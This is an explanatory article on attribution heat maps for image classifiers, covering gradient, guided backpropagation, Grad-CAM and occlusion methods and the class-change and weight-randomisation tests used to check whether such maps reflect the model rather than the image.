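# Attribution heat maps that show the image rather than the model's prediction

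## What is an attribution heat map meant to show?

An attribution heat map gives each pixel or region of an image a score meant to show how much it mattered to a neural network's prediction. Software usually displays the scores as colours over the image. Many authors call this a saliency map. An attribution method computes the map from a trained model, an image and a chosen class. Developers use these maps to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence and to look for faults in it.

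In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) use a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, and a widely distributed image classifier called Inception v3. Several attribution methods produce maps of this photograph in which the shape of the bird is visible. The bird may appear because the pixels on its head and body raised the model's junco score. It may also appear because the method picks out shapes in the photograph, and would do so whatever the network had computed. A viewer can't tell which explanation is right by inspecting the map. For other photographs, Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. Some of the heat maps looked strikingly similar to that output.

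### From picture to score

An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out one number for every class it knows. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Call the list $x$. For each class $c$ the network computes a raw score $S_c(x)$, the logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

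$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Attribution methods mostly explain the logit, which is the raw score for a class before it is converted to a probability. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score to generate images that represent a class.

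The network computes logits from pixels through a stack of layers, whose weights are all learned in training. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records the weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. These sums form a feature map, which has high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Each value then passes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Many networks also pool, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Later layers apply new filters to the feature maps of earlier ones. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examined a network whose second layer responded to corners and edges, and whose fourth layer responded to things like dog faces and birds' legs.

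There is no unique way to divide a prediction among an image's pixels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that there are as many unknown scores as input values, but only one prediction to constrain them. Every method therefore adds an assumption about what importance means.

### Scores from the gradient

The simplest idea is sensitivity. Nudge one pixel value slightly and see how fast the logit changes. The gradient is the list of these rates of change, one for each input value:

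$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient of the logit with respect to every pixel value in one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues made heat maps from these gradients by dropping the signs and keeping the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. Dropping the signs makes sense because the classifier should recognise both a dark ball on a bright background, which gives a negative gradient, and a white ball on a dark background, which gives a positive one.

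Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that much of the speckle is meaningless, because the derivative can swing sharply between two images that a person cannot tell apart. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

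A noise level of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave good results on the images tested, and using more than 50 noisy copies changed little.

Sensitivity is not contribution, though. Gradient times input tries to measure the latter by multiplying each derivative by the pixel's own value (the symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry):

$$E_{\text{G}\odot\text{I}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

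Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues introduced the product of gradient and input in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Multiplying by the input makes maps sharper, but some of that sharpness may come straight from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues note that an edge between black and white in the picture can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. They also note that a pixel with value zero always scores zero. If zero encodes black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. A tutorial, *Robust Explainability* (2021), calls the input in this product a "model-independent filter".

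Both methods fail in another way when the logit has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The function climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it is the only thing that raised the output from 0 to 1. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline $\bar{x}$ that stands for the absence of evidence, often an all-black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image and multiplies by the distance travelled:

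$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-input example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in output. In general, for networks made of the usual layers, the scores always add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x})$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

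### A model with two inputs

The differences are easiest to see in a model small enough to check by hand. For example, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with weights $w = (3, 1)$ outputs 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8 for the input $x = (1, 5)$.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 5 | 8 |
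| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The gradient ranks the first input higher, and gradient times input ranks the second higher. Both rankings are correct, because a small increase in $x_1$ moves the output three times as much as the same increase in $x_2$, while $x_2$ supplies 5 of the output's 8 units. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls attributions of the first kind local and those of the second kind global. A user who reads "importance" off a heat map without knowing which kind it shows can get the ranking backwards.

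The last row shows how the baseline affects the scores. The input $x_1$ gets a score of zero because it equals its baseline value, even though it has the larger weight. The scores sum to 4 because the output at the baseline is already 4.

For any linear model, the gradient is $w$ at every point of the path, so its average is $w$, and Integrated Gradients gives $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w$. In their discussion of the linear case, Adebayo and colleagues give $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w/2$ because they mistakenly wrote $w\alpha$ instead of $w$ inside the integral. With the numbers above and a baseline of zero, the halved scores would be 1.5 and 2.5, which sum to 4, but the output has risen by 8. The error does not affect their argument, because scaling every score by the same factor does not change the pattern in the map.

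### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Some methods keep the backward pass but tamper with what happens at each ReLU. Let $z$ be the number that entered the ReLU on the way forward and $R$ the signal that arrives at it on the way back. The true gradient lets $R$ through if $z$ was positive. DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus proposed, ignores $z$ and lets $R$ through if $R$ itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) in *Striving for Simplicity*, requires both:

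$$R_{\text{grad}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\,R \qquad R_{\text{deconv}} = \mathbf{1}[R > 0]\,R \qquad R_{\text{guided}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\,\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\,R$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Four ReLUs with invented numbers cover every combination of signs:

| | ReLU A | ReLU B | ReLU C | ReLU D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value going forward, $z$ | 2 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
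| Signal coming back, $R$ | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Gradient passes on | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeconvNet passes on | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see which pattern in an image excites a given unit deep inside the network. They set every other activation in that unit's layer to zero, then ran the network's operations in reverse, putting each pooled value back where the maximum had been, removing negative values, and applying the same filters flipped. They expected the reconstruction to resemble a small piece of the original image. Simonyan and colleagues then showed that this procedure is the same as backpropagation except at the ReLU step, so it can also start from a logit. Springenberg and colleagues blocked negative signals because those come from neurons that lower the activation of the unit under study, and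 the pictures became much cleaner.

Springenberg and colleagues point out that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient, so a high score does not mean that the logit would change quickly if that part of the image changed. Wang and colleagues add that neither method can identify influences that count against the output.

Relevance propagation departs further from the gradient by treating the logit as a quantity to divide among the pixels. Starting at the output, each unit passes its share down to the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what each supplied, until the whole amount has reached the pixels. Ancona and colleagues proved that one common rule for dividing the shares gives gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, but the many other rules can behave very differently.

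### Coarse maps and covered patches

Grad-CAM does not go back to the pixels at all. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop at the last convolutional layer, on the expectation that its feature maps respond to object parts and still keep track of where those parts are. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map, with $Z$ positions. The method averages the gradient of the class's logit over each feature map to get one weight per map, then adds up the maps with these weights and discards negative totals:

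$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For the older networks VGG and AlexNet the result is a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the image. On a photograph of a cat and a dog it can mark the cat but not the stripes that make it a tiger cat. For fine detail Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the stretched map by guided backpropagation, pixel by pixel, and call the product Guided Grad-CAM:

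$$E_{\text{Guided Grad-CAM}} = E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} \odot E_{\text{guided}}$$

All the fine structure in that product comes from the guided factor, along with any fault the guided factor has.

Occlusion needs no gradient. Cover part of the image, run the network again, and record how far the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and with the face hidden and the ball in view the network's top answer became "tennis ball". If one covers a single input at a time with zero, the score is

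$$E_i(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } x_i = 0)$$

For the two-input model this gives 3 and 5, the same as gradient times input. An advantage of occlusion is that each score is an actual change in the model's output. But it is slow, since every position needs its own run, and the result depends on the size of the square. Ancona and colleagues show that their map concentrated on the main subject only with larger squares. A grey patch also makes a picture unusual, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the output may fall after such a change simply because the network was not trained on anything like it.

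### Plausible and faithful

A heat map is plausible if it looks right to a person, and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies equally to images. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

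A heat map can also help users without accurately showing what drove the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what drove the output.

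Researchers have relied heavily on plausibility to judge image heat maps. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they inspected 200 randomly chosen images for "visual coherence", meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not on the background. This criterion assumes that the network relies on the object alone. If a classifier recognises a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, the map should highlight the leaf too, and Sundararajan and colleagues show a map that does. An implausible map is just as hard to interpret. In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network labels a photograph of a dog "greyhound", and Grad-CAM highlights the area around a book in front of the dog. Either the network used the book or the method went wrong, and the map alone is not enough to tell which.

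Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be faithful in every case, since an explanation simplifies what it explains. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That is sensible, but an explanation of a prediction has to depend on the class and on the model to be faithful at all.

If a heat map is the same for "junco" and "tennis ball", it contains no information about why the network chose one over the other. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore ask that a good visual explanation be class-discriminative. The amount by which a map changes with the class is its class sensitivity. However, two classes can use the same evidence in opposite directions, as with weights (3, 1) and (−3, −1) in the two-input model. Their gradient maps are then identical once the signs are removed, as they should be. A fair check therefore keeps the signs or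 compares classes that should depend on different evidence.

Everything the network learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same when those weights are replaced with random numbers cannot show what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that some widely used methods produce such maps. They concede that these maps might still carry information about the network's architecture, but that is rarely what the user wanted to know. The edge detector's output depends only on the photograph, so it carries no information about the network's weights or its architecture.

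A heat map that changes with the class and the model's weights is, by that fact alone, only weak evidence that it explains the prediction. A routine that drew new random speckle for every class and every set of weights would also meet this requirement, though its maps would not explain anything.

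## Does the heat map change when a different class is explained?

To check whether a heat map depends on the class, one can compute maps for two different logits, using the same network and photograph, and compare them. This requires no retraining or new data.

The result depends on which second class the tester picks. A class drawn at random from a thousand will usually have nothing to do with the picture, so its map should look different. The class the network scores second-highest is often similar to the top one, so similar maps are less suspicious in that case. The result also depends on whether researchers compare the maps by eye, by pixel-by-pixel distance, or by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images.

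### Maps that ignore the chosen unit

*Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) studied methods that send a signal backwards through a network from the unit being explained, for example the logit for "junco". These methods also use a record of the forward pass, which includes the position of the maximum in each pooling window and, in most variants, which ReLUs were active. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran one photograph through AlexNet, kept that record fixed, and changed only the unit being explained. They used the most active unit, then another unit picked at random, then a random positive mixture of all the units. The maps barely differed, particularly for deep layers, because they depended mostly on the record, which is the same whichever class is explained.

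This weakens Zeiler and Fergus's interpretation of their DeconvNet pictures. They had picked images from a large collection that strongly activated a unit, so each image was already typical of that unit before the backward pass. A clear picture of a dog's face from a "dog face" unit may therefore be due more to the choice of photograph than to the method.

The maps were still good at finding objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi fed them to a program that cuts the foreground out of a photograph, and tested the result on 4,276 images. With gradient maps from AlexNet, the program labelled 82.8 per cent of pixels correctly, against 79.0 per cent with a fixed blob in the middle of the frame. Only 215 of the 445 object categories tested were among the network's 1,000 classes. The maps could therefore help to cut out an object even when the network had no logit for it. This is useful for segmentation,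 but it is a reason to doubt that the maps explain a particular logit.

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) got a different result for the plain gradient. They ran a photograph of a tabby cat through VGG-16 and explained the highest logit, then several random logits. The gradient map changed greatly from one logit to the next, while the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps were much cleaner and stayed almost the same. They then explained two random logits for each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs and averaged the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for either of the other methods.

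They also altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person would still see a panda, but VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed, even though it was supposed to explain a completely different prediction.

Mahendran and Vedaldi found that even the gradient map hardly depends on the class, but they used a different network and judged the maps by eye, whereas Nie and colleagues also measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between maps. Gradient maps are speckled, and two speckled patterns can differ at almost every pixel while covering the same cat. Both findings may well be right if the fine pattern changes much more than the region it covers. A large pixel distance is weak evidence in any case, because Nie and colleagues also found large distances between gradient maps in a VGG-16 with random weights,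 which has learned nothing about any class.

### Correct class against random class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied the test to a wider range of methods. They used a six-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (a set of small pictures in ten classes) and two much deeper ones, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. For each of 200 validation images, they computed one map for the correct class and one for a random class, then measured the similarity of the two maps with SSIM.

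SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods whose backward signal, according to Sixt and colleagues' analysis, converges to a single pattern whatever the output layer sends back. They count guided backpropagation and DeconvNet among these, along with relevance propagation under the rules that favour positive contributions. For the other methods, SSIM lay between 0.4 and 0.8. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image, was the only modified backward pass in this lower group. The relevance rule that amounts to gradient times input was also in it, but Sixt and colleagues count that as a gradient method.

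An SSIM of 0.8 is not low, but there is no agreed threshold for passing this test. Two maps of the same photograph can share some structure even if the method responds to the class. That shared structure doesn't explain a score near 1 when the second class is random.

In their most striking example, Sixt and colleagues explained VGG-16's output for a picture of a cat and a dog, using the relevance rule that passes back only positive contributions. They made one map for "Persian cat" and another for "King Charles spaniel". After they rescaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference, which is built from absolute pixel differences, was 0.000371. A user who saw only the first map would think it showed the evidence for the cat, even though the map for the spaniel was nearly identical.

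In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) used relevance propagation on AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet to make maps for the top three predictions and for a mixture of ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. The maps were almost identical. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the "zebra" map and the "elephant" map each showed both animals.

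Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why so few people noticed. Most pictures in the standard test sets show one kind of object, so a map that marks whatever object is there looks right for the correct class. When a map does look odd, people can easily blame the network, since nobody knows the true explanation.

### When similar maps are correct

Two classes may depend on the same evidence. If a photograph shows only a dog, the pixels that support "terrier" and those that support "poodle" are probably all on the dog, so even a faithful method may mark the same area for both if its maps are coarse.

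Objects that often appear together cause a related difficulty. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the network's map for a sink lands on the faucet. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure because they want to locate the object, but the map could still be accurate as an explanation. Sinks and faucets usually appear together in photographs, so the network may have learned to recognise a sink by its faucet, in which case the maps for the two should overlap.

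Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested Grad-CAM and four related methods on four convolutional networks and two sets of photographs. For each image, they generated heat maps for the network's first and second choices, took the top 5 per cent of pixels from each map, and calculated the share that the two maps had in common. A method passed if the median share was significantly below one half. Most of the methods failed, and Williamson and colleagues report that the maps overlapped even for quite unrelated classes.

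The threshold is lenient, because two random selections of 5 per cent would share only about 5 per cent of their pixels. But the network's top two choices are the pair most likely to share evidence, so some of the overlap may be legitimate. Overlap is harder to justify when the classes are unrelated. Failing the test also doesn't prove that a method is insensitive to the class, because a small sample alone can keep a result from reaching significance.

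Grad-CAM's design helps explain the overlap, because only the weights $\alpha_k^c$ change with the class, while the feature maps stay the same. If a picture contains one object, most of the active feature maps may peak over it, and then almost any positive mixture of them will too. Selvaraju and colleagues showed Grad-CAM separating a cat from a dog in one photograph. This is compatible with the explanation above, because different feature maps are active over the two animals, so changing the weights can move the highlight.

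A fairer test uses pictures that contain two clearly different objects, such as a zebra and an elephant, and makes a heat map for each class. If the zebra map still covers the elephant, shared evidence between the classes is an unlikely explanation. But a network could treat an elephant as a sign of savannah, and therefore of zebras, so some researchers tile unrelated photographs into one grid.

### Subtracting the map of the competing classes

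If the maps for two classes are nearly the same, one remedy is to subtract what they share. Zhang and colleagues did this for excitation backpropagation, which passes a score back only through positive weights. Their "elephant" map failed to suppress a zebra in the same picture. They therefore built an imaginary "non-elephant" unit by reversing the sign of every weight into the elephant logit, computed its map as well, and kept only the positive part of the difference:

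$$E_{\text{contrast}} = \max\big(0,\; E_{c} - E_{\text{not } c}\big)$$

Invented numbers for three regions of such a photograph show the effect:

| Region | "Elephant" map | "Non-elephant" map | Difference | Contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Elephant | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Grass | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0 |

The original map gives the zebra the highest score, and the contrastive map marks only the elephant. But the remaining score is small, and software that rescales it to full brightness will hide how little the two maps differed.

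Zhang and colleagues devised the Pointing Game to measure the gain. The experimenter names an object in the picture, and the map scores a hit if its highest point falls on that object. They used 4,952 images from the PASCAL VOC07 collection and 40,137 from the COCO collection. In the difficult images, the named object is small and at least one object of another category is present. The table gives the percentage of hits on these images for GoogleNet.

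| Method | VOC07, difficult images | COCO, difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Always the centre of the image | 42.6 | 19.4 |
| DeconvNet | 49.4 | 27.9 |
| Gradient | 61.4 | 36.3 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 60.4 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 72.3 | 48.3 |

Contrast adds about 11 or 12 points to excitation backpropagation's score, and it raised DeconvNet's from 49.4 to 67.7 on the difficult VOC07 images. It does not help unsigned gradient maps, because reversing the weights only flips the gradient's signs, so the subtraction leaves an empty map. The gradient's own score is well above DeconvNet's, which suggests that the region a gradient map covers depends partly on the class.

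A drawback of contrastive maps is that they tend to keep only the most distinctive part of an object. When Zhang and colleagues used maps to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs, the error rate was 38.7 per cent for plain excitation backpropagation and 57.0 per cent for the contrastive version.

Gu and colleagues applied the same idea to relevance propagation. Besides reversing the weights, they tried spreading the explained class's score evenly over all the other classes and subtracting the resulting map. With either version, the "zebra" map highlighted the zebra and the "elephant" map highlighted the elephant. They then replaced a 9 by 9 patch around each map's highest point with average pixel values and measured how far the correct class's score fell. On AlexNet, it fell by 0.162 for ordinary relevance propagation and by 0.209 and 0.203 for the contrastive versions.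 On VGG16, the improvement was slight, from 0.371 for ordinary relevance propagation to 0.384 and 0.391 for the contrastive versions, and guided backpropagation produced the largest fall, 0.448.

That last number looks odd, since guided backpropagation hardly depends on the class. Gu and colleagues meant the experiment to measure how well a map picks out one class, but they explained only the correct class, on photographs that mostly show one kind of object. Covering a conspicuous point on that object lowers the score, and a method can find such a point without using the class.

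Williamson and colleagues' method, CASE, does the subtraction inside Grad-CAM. It finds the classes that the network most often confuses with the explained class, averages their gradients, and removes the component of the explained class's gradient that points in the direction of that average. The maps for the top two classes then overlap less, and covering the highlighted pixels lowers the network's confidence about as much as with the other methods. Less overlap is close to guaranteed, though, because CASE deletes evidence that the classes share. Its maps show what favors the explained class over the others, so they may leave out pixels that the network did use.

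Sixt and colleagues do not think that contrast fixes the underlying methods. Their contrastive relevance maps look much like an amplified version of the tiny difference between the cat and dog maps. They grant that contrastive excitation backpropagation is more sensitive to the class. But the correction acts only at the last layer, and they expect the sensitivity to disappear in a network with more fully connected layers after the convolutions.

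### Attention maps have no class to change

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, attention weights determine how much information each token receives from each of the others. In the standard design, an extra class token collects information from the patches, and a final layer turns that token into logits.

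A raw attention map shows how much weight the class token gives to each patch in one layer. Attention rollout combines all $L$ layers. It averages the attention weights of layer $l$ into one matrix $A_l$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ because each token also carries its own content forward, and multiplies the results:

$$\text{Rollout} = \tilde{A}_L \tilde{A}_{L-1} \cdots \tilde{A}_1, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)$$

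The class $c$ is not in this formula and enters only afterwards, when the network computes $S_c = v_c^\top z + b_c$ from the final class token $z$, using class-specific weights $v_c$ and a class-specific constant $b_c$. Raw attention and rollout therefore give one map per image, and the SSIM between the "cat" and "dog" maps is exactly 1. Such a map describes how the network moved information between patches, but it cannot show which patches favoured the dog over the cat.

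Other methods do start from a chosen logit. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adapts relevance propagation to vision transformers. It scores the maps for the predicted class and for a target class separately, by removing patches and measuring how the output changes. These scores measure how well each map ranks the patches for its own class, but not how much the two maps differ. The experiments of Sixt and colleagues and of Williamson and colleagues don't show how much the maps differ in vision transformers either, because they used only convolutional networks.

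An example in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses a picture suited to this test but explains only one class. The picture shows a dog and a cat, and a vision transformer gives "basenji", a breed of dog, a logit of 8.14 and "Siamese cat" 7.59. The method ranks the patches for the dog class, keeps the highest-ranked ones, and fills in the rest from an image that favours neither animal. Keeping 2 per cent of the patches was enough to make "basenji" the top prediction. A class-change test would also need the ranking for "Siamese cat".

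## Does the heat map change when the model's learning is destroyed?

Another way to test a heat map is to compare it with one made for the same photograph and class by a network that is useless for classifying new images. Adebayo and colleagues devised two such tests. Their parameter-randomisation test replaces the original network's learned weights with random numbers. Their label-randomisation test uses a second network with the same architecture, trained on shuffled labels. If the two heat maps look alike, the resemblance probably comes from the photograph or the architecture rather than from anything the original network learned about the classes.

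### Replacing the weights with random numbers

The main experiment used Inception v3, which puts the correct ImageNet class among its top five predictions for 93.9 per cent of test images. Adebayo and colleagues first computed heat maps from the trained network. They then replaced the weights of the last layer, which outputs the logits, with random numbers and recomputed the maps. Next they randomised the block of layers below it as well, and so on towards the input, a procedure they call cascading randomisation. After 17 steps, every block was random, including its biases and normalisation settings.

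They also randomised one layer at a time and left the other layers as trained. In a cascade, every layer above a given block is already random when that block is randomised, so a late change in the map may come from the combined effect of all the random layers. If only one layer is random, any change must come from randomising that layer.

The cascade ruins the predictions at its first step, because a random last layer gives the classes arbitrary logits. A map that explains the prediction should therefore change at that step, not only once the randomness reaches the layers nearest the image. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the same features, so giving "junco" random weights amounts to explaining an invented class on an otherwise intact network. A method whose maps hardly change with the class will probably do badly at this step.

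Adebayo and colleagues repeated the tests on two small networks. One had two convolutional layers and reached 99.2 per cent test accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The other had only fully connected layers and reached 98.7 per cent. They also used Fashion MNIST, which has small pictures of clothes. The results were the same whether they drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution or a uniform one.

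### Four measures of similarity

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by eye and with four measures. Two of these are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which orders the pixels of each map by score and measures how well the two orders agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ pixels without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and close to 0 for unrelated maps. One version ranks the scores with their signs, so evidence against the class ranks lowest, and the other ranks their absolute values.

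Invented scores for five pixels show how far the two versions can disagree:

| Pixel | Trained network | Randomised network |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| D | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the signs are ignored, both maps rank the pixels A, B, C, D, E from lowest to highest, and the correlation is 1. With the signs included, the squared rank differences are 1, 1, 9, 9 and 0, which add up to 20, so $\rho = 1 - 120/120 = 0$. Software that colours pixels by the absolute value of the score would show two nearly identical pictures, although four of the five pixels have switched between supporting and opposing the class.

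For the ImageNet maps, Adebayo and colleagues added SSIM and a measure based on edge orientation. The second measure divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records the edge directions in each cell, and correlates the records from the two maps. It responds to outlines, so it can stay high when a bird's shape remains but the scores inside it change.

To check that these measures do not produce high values by chance, they compared the gradient map with random noise for 50 ImageNet photographs. The average of every measure was within 0.002 of zero. This is an easy baseline, because two maps of the same photograph may be more alike than a map and random noise, even if neither map depends much on the network's weights.

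### Which methods passed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Their maps changed as the weights became random, so they do depend on what the network learned.

Guided backpropagation failed because its maps changed little as the upper layers were randomised from the top down, even though the predictions were already useless. Guided Grad-CAM also failed, because it takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation.

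Adebayo and colleagues found a particularly clear case outside ImageNet. They used Inception v4, a related network, trained to estimate a child's age in months from an X-ray of the bones. The guided backpropagation map from this network was virtually indistinguishable from one made with a copy whose weights were completely random. Since the untrained copy also produces the bone outlines, they aren't evidence that the trained network learned to look at the right structures, though a radiologist might well read them that way.

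Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result, much like the five-pixel example. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs, and the signed rank correlation fell to about zero. But the bird was still visible, partly because both methods multiply by the input, and the measures that ignore sign or respond to outlines remained high. Whether these methods pass therefore depends on whether the user reads the signs. Someone who sees only a bright bird on a dark background can't tell the trained network from the randomised one.

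### Training on shuffled labels

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it may be too extreme a comparison. The label-randomisation test instead uses a network that was trained but learned the wrong thing. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so that one picture of a 3 might be labelled 7 and another 0. They trained the small networks until they gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of the training examples. Since the labels no longer had anything to do with the pictures, the networks could only do this by memorising the examples, and their accuracy on new pictures was no better than chance.

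They then compared this network's maps with those from a network trained on the true labels, using the same test pictures. A faithful map for the properly trained network might highlight the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8. The other network has no general rule for telling the two digits apart, so its map should look different.

The methods behaved much as before. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them as explanations. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many signs changed but the digit remained easy to see. The effect is especially strong on MNIST because most background pixels are zero and always score zero, so the digit stands out whatever the network has learned.

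This test is slower than the first because it needs a second round of training. Adebayo and colleagues ran it only on the small networks, so their results provide no direct evidence about how maps from Inception v3 would behave.

### Comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector uses no trained model, so its output for a photograph stays the same when someone randomises a network's weights or shuffles its training labels. It fails both tests, yet some heat maps look very much like its output.

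Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied a photograph by its edge map, which blacked out everything except the edges, and computed heat maps for the result. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new heat maps looked much like those for the full photograph. Adebayo and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods mostly use edges.

The resemblance alone doesn't show that a method ignores the network, because a classifier may rely on the outline of a beak, and a faithful map would then follow that outline too. The comparison is convincing because guided backpropagation still produces the same outlines after the learned weights are destroyed.

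An edge map can, by coincidence, highlight features that a network did use. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this puts viewers at risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Someone who knows that the photograph shows a junco and that the network answered "junco" expects the heat map to highlight the bird. An outline of the bird meets that expectation, so the viewer has little reason to ask whether the map depends on the network's weights.

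### What a failure rules out

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method that fails is inadequate for tasks that depend on the model or its training data, such as debugging a model, explaining the relationship it learned between inputs and outputs, and finding outliers in the data. For example, if a faulty file overwrote the upper layers of a classifier with noise, a developer who checked it with guided backpropagation would see the same outlines as before. If the fault is in the labels instead, the map may still cover the object, as it did for the networks trained on shuffled labels.

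Adebayo and colleagues would still allow maps from a failing method for tasks where knowing the architecture alone is enough, because even an untrained convolutional network processes images in a non-trivial way. Other researchers have used such networks to remove noise from a picture or fill in missing parts without additional training data.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" does not claim that a method that passes its tests is faithful. It describes the tests as a way to rule methods out, and calls itself a stepping stone towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Later researchers have questioned whether the tests are fair, particularly their choice of task and similarity measure.

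### A rerun on diseased leaves

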